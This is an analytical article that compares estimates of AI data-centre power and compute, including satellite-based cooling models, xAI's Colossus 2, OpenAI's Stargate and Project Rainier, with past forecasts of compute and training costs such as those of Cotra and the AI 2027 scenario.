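Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For example, a Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converts into 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW.

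The method gives badly wrong estimates if the analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove much more heat, and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so analysts can't use the method to estimate their power.

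Permits help with sites that are hard to assess from overhead images. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the documents list how many there are and their size. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower, so adding up the generators' capacity can underestimate that demand. Permits also describe plans, which can change after approval.

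Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1 GW could easily have 0.7 or 1.4 GW. When Epoch AI compared its cooling model's results with other available estimates, the results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. This is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data after finding larger errors. A fairer test would use only sites that were not used in the tuning.

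Outsiders can't easily repeat the work either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Colossus 2: a gigawatt several months early

In January 2026 Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2, xAI's new data centre in Memphis, was running at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported that about 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips were already in use there.

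Satellite evidence pointed to about a quarter of that power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW, and gas turbines that appeared to be connected by October. Epoch AI matched this to the site's first 110,000 GB200s. At 2,090 watts each, those chips needed about 230 MW of IT power. Epoch AI gives 239 MW because it starts from SpaceX's rounded figure of 210 MW. An image from 13 January showed more cooling equipment, some still under construction, and Epoch AI left its estimate unchanged.

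More generous readings of the claim don't reach 1 GW either.

| What the claim might cover in January 2026 | Power |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2, IT power | 239 MW |
| Colossus 2, whole site | about 335 MW |
| Colossus 1 and 2, IT power | about 590 MW |
| Colossus 1 and 2, whole sites | about 830 MW |

The whole-site figures use Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4. Analysts at SemiAccurate used aerial photographs to estimate the site's power supply in January at 0.4 GW, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*. That is close to the 335 MW in the table.

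Epoch AI could be wrong about when the second group of 110,000 chips started running, and it gives a one-in-three chance that some were running by the end of 2025. But even if all of them had been running in January, Colossus 2 would have had only 490 MW of IT power.

SpaceX's own figures are also inconsistent with Musk's claim. In a May filing to list its shares, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, reported about 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and 2 together. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX gave the same total for 31 March. Colossus 1 accounted for at least 0.3 GW, so more than two months after Musk's claim, Colossus 2 had at most about 0.7 GW.

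The January chip count was probably also a planned figure. On 25 September, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s (Heffernan, 2026, *SpaceX*). The total, 550,000, is the same number that Hardwareluxx had reported as running eight months earlier.

SpaceX's later disclosures fit the chip counts much better. The "nameplate" figures below come from the company. The other column is the chip count from Epoch AI or Musk multiplied by the IT power per chip.

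| Date | SpaceX's nameplate figure | IT power from chip counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.59 GW |
| End of March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.84 GW |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.30 GW |
| End of September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.56 GW |

OKdiario's *Es oficial* (2026) reports the 1.7 GW figure and attributes the growth to Colossus 2. The gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 GW in 2026 may exist because SpaceX counts chips before they are running. Heffernan reports that "nameplate" means the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one draws. In September the gap was equivalent to about 64,000 GB300s, and Musk had just said that another 220,000 would be fully operational the following week.

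Heffernan isn't a very reliable source on data-centre power. He lists 1,632 MW as already live at Meta's Hyperion site, citing Epoch AI's database, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,632 MW as the projection for 2028.

The table is also a weaker test than it looks, because many of the chip counts come from SpaceX. Epoch AI used the filing to interpret the images, then checked whether the visible equipment could support the chips. In June it estimated that the cooling could handle about 850 MW, less than the 946 MW the chips needed. The shortfall is well within the model's error, so the images support SpaceX's figure but can't confirm it precisely.

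By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e (about 580,000 Blackwell chips), which made it the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knew of. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) describes a much faster expansion planned by Musk, under which Colossus 2 should have had 990,000 chips by the end of November. Epoch AI's count may lag behind the site, but most of the difference is probably chips that weren't running yet.

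Electricity supply could limit the site. ServerNews reports 89 gas turbines that can generate about 2.5 GW, but says environmental rules will limit SpaceX to 1.24 GW from its own turbines. The grid should supply another 1.2 GW. An analyst who counted turbines in a photograph and assumed they could all run would overestimate the site's own generation by about a factor of two.

Spending is another check on capacity estimates. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. SpaceX's AI division invested $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough for just over 1 GW. This is consistent with the 1.1 GW growth in its nameplate capacity in the year to September.

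SpaceX's next target looks difficult by the same calculation. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Musk wants close to 10 GW by the end of 2027. Servers and networking for another 8.3 GW would cost about $216 billion. In October SpaceX agreed to lease equipment worth about $40 billion, enough for roughly 1.5 GW.

### OpenAI: ten gigawatts under contract

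OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had met its goal of 10 GW in the United States, originally set for 2029. It said only that it had secured this capacity, and it added the last 3 GW in 90 days, which is faster than anyone builds data centres. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* calls the total "AI compute capacity", which sounds like working hardware.

The 10 GW therefore belongs in the "contracted" row, while the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 was in operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) shows a wide gap between planned and operating capacity at Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. In April, its seven American sites had over 9 GW planned and about 0.3 GW running, all of it in Abilene, Texas.

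On 17 April Epoch AI reported that 0.6 GW was in operation at Abilene. Six days later it halved the figure to 0.3 GW, because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was running. Epoch AI had a good estimate of each building's power capacity. Six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and it had settled on 147 MW. Four buildings at 147 MW make 0.59 GW, so the mistake was evidently to count all four as fully operational, which better measurements of the cooling equipment wouldn't have prevented.

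OpenAI's earlier announcements also mixed plans with likely capacity. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that three new sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts". It later abandoned the expansion, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site. OpenAI also said that the sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, could grow to 1.5 GW within 18 months, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. By April 2026 Epoch AI could see some cleared land at Lordstown but no large data centre under construction. Epoch AI expected no more than 0.3 GW there, and didn't expect the Texas site to be complete until the end of 2028.

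Contracted hardware can still come online on time. Epoch AI predicted in April that Abilene would reach full size in the last quarter of 2026. According to its *AI data centers updates*, the site had 824 MW of IT power by 1 November, or about 1.15 GW including cooling, and just over a million H100 equivalents.

The number of H100e that 10 GW can support depends on when the chips arrive and whether the figure refers to IT power or building power. With GB200s, 10 GW of IT power would support 12 million H100e, while 10 GW of building power would support about 8.6 million. Epoch AI expects the 9 GW planned at Stargate to support about 20 million, because later chips will use less electricity for the same work. An analyst who applies the efficiency of future chips to the present fleet could therefore more than double the estimate of its computing power, on top of any error about what is running.

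### Project Rainier and Z.ai

Two methods appear to give similar results for Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, the chips would need about 610 MW, and Epoch AI put the site's IT power at over 600 MW.

The agreement is partly circular, because the 871 watts also comes from Epoch AI's work on data centres. Amazon hasn't published the chip's power. For servers without good specifications, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74, based on Nvidia's GB200. That would give about 871 watts for a 500-watt chip, so Epoch AI probably assumed that Amazon's servers have the same overheads as Nvidia's. If Epoch AI also used the 871 watts to work out the number of chips from the site's power, the two estimates would have to agree.

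Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total is better evidence because it is independent of the site model. It is consistent with 700,000 chips at the main campus of their biggest outside customer, but it would also be consistent with 500,000 or 900,000. A chip count from Amazon for this one site would be much more useful. By late November 2026 the campus had grown to 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e.

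A report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has a 1 GW site is much harder to believe if it means the hardware is already running. The site would be the third-largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's list, close behind New Carlisle. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute in the year to mid-2025. Epoch AI's construction cost figures put a gigawatt at about $38 billion, 176 times as much. Another company could pay for the site, and Z.ai may have raised a lot of money since, but a report on its own is only evidence that the site has reached the "announced" stage.

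Even if the power figure is right, the site would have far fewer H100e than an American site with the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or 476 per megawatt. At that ratio, 1 GW would support 476,000 H100e, less than half as many as GB200s would provide. Supplying that many would take about 90% of Huawei's total sales in 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI.

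The ratio for Chinese sites is very uncertain. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, though its estimate of the site's power barely changed. It had assumed that all the chips were Huawei's 910C, and now thinks the site has a mix that includes older chips and Nvidia H20s. At Wuhu's new ratio, 1 GW would support only about 270,000 H100e.

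Knowing the Z.ai site's location would make the claim testable, because satellite images would show how many halls exist and a power connection is hard to hide. Purchase records or chip shipments would then help establish what is inside.

### Adding up the known sites

By late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. The five largest have about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the rest have 700 to 1,100 per megawatt, the tracked sites hold roughly 13 to 17 million H100e. This is a useful minimum for the world's operating stock in late 2026, based largely on visible equipment.

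Scaling the site total up to a world total does not test the sales estimate, because Epoch AI used its own sales data to calculate the sites' share of world compute. It estimates that its sites account for 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Dividing the site total by 46% gives 28 to 37 million H100e. This is close to the 30 to 42 million that the sales trend implies for the end of the year, but the calculation mostly reproduces the sales estimate.

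None of these figures measures how much electricity the sites use, which typically averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch AI describes Colossus 2 as "drawing 1,246 MW", but at those rates the average would be 750 to 1,000 MW.

### When rising costs would stop the growth

Forecasts of the largest affordable training run are harder to score than claims about buildings because they combine several trends. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly, so the cost of the largest runs was rising roughly tenfold every year or so.

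Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018) argued that this growth in training compute could last at most another three and a half to ten years, depending on how much money people were willing to spend. *AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated that if the trend continued, a single training run would cost more than the annual output of the American economy by about 2026. It concluded that growth had to slow well before then.

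Their arithmetic holds up. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of OpenAI's trend, used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. Doubling every three and a half months would have led to a run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by mid-2025. At 30% of peak 8-bit speed and $1.70 per H100e-hour, that run would have cost about $16 trillion, roughly half of America's annual output. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is estimated to have used 40,000 times less compute.

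The trend had ended before cost made it impossible to continue. GPT-3 used about as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, and training it cost only millions of dollars. Developers could have afforded to spend much more but weren't yet convinced it was worthwhile. The growth rate was the weak input because it came from a few years when researchers were catching up with hardware that already existed.

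The largest runs went on to grow about fivefold a year after these papers, so it would have been badly wrong to conclude from them that growth in compute was nearly over. At that pace, if computing power per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, the cost of the largest run rises by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Starting from the roughly $500 million estimated for Grok 4, a run would cost 1% of American output in about 2030. The same method with a slower growth rate therefore puts the limit several years later.

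Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) started from what a developer would be willing to pay. She assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that this amount would double every two and a half years. These figures give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, close to the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

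Two of Cotra's errors partly offset each other. Grok 4 apparently cost half as much as Cotra assumed, and each dollar bought about two and a half times as much compute. The forecast for spending after 2025 looks much too low. If spending doubled every two years, the largest run would cost $1.4 billion in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, so even a tenth of that would provide $5 billion for final training runs.

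### AI 2027's hundred million H100e

In April 2025, Dean forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* that the world would have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. His yearly figures can be checked before then.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million H100e | 45–53 million on the current trend |
| 2027 | 100 million H100e | 107–136 million if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year |

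The forecast has been slightly too low so far. Sales growth could slow noticeably in 2027 and the total would still reach 100 million, since that requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.2 times over 2026 sales. But Dean calls these chips "available", and installation delays of one or two quarters mean the number running would probably pass 100 million some months later.

His world total for 2025 was more accurate than its parts. For three companies whose gains in that year Epoch AI's data cover, the results were:

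| Company | Forecast gain in 2025 | Gain on Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 million H100e | 3.6 million |
| Meta | 1.6 million H100e | 1.5 million |
| xAI | 1.3 million H100e | 0.4 million |

For xAI, Dean relied on an announcement that the company would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. According to OKdiario, SpaceX's AI division invested only $8.1 billion in the first nine months of that year and $40 billion in the same months of 2026, so the spending came about a year late. Treating the announcement as a purchase made the xAI forecast three times too high, but the low figure for Google more than offset this error in the total.

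Dean also underestimated spending across the industry. He forecast that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026. Microsoft, Google and Meta alone plan to invest about $540 billion this year, though some of that is for things other than AI data centres.

Dean's least accurate input was electricity. He estimated that AI data centres would require 15 GW in 2025, about half of what Epoch AI calculates for all the chips sold by then. He assumed that each H100e bought that year would need 750 watts, including power for the rest of the data centre, but a GB200 needs about 1,100 watts per H100e and an H100 needs nearly 2,000.

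Dean's forecast of 62 GW for 2027 is therefore also too low. If the chips sold through 2025 need 30 GW, and the next 80 million H100e need only the 550 watts each that he assumes for 2027, the total is 74 GW. At the GB200's efficiency, it would be nearly 120 GW. Someone who accepted both his chip and power forecasts would correctly expect 100 million H100e but seriously underestimate how many would have to wait for power.

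Delays can throw off forecasts even for sites already under construction. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW in February 2026 and Abilene in July. If those figures refer to whole-site power, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between April and June and Abilene around the end of October, both a few months late.
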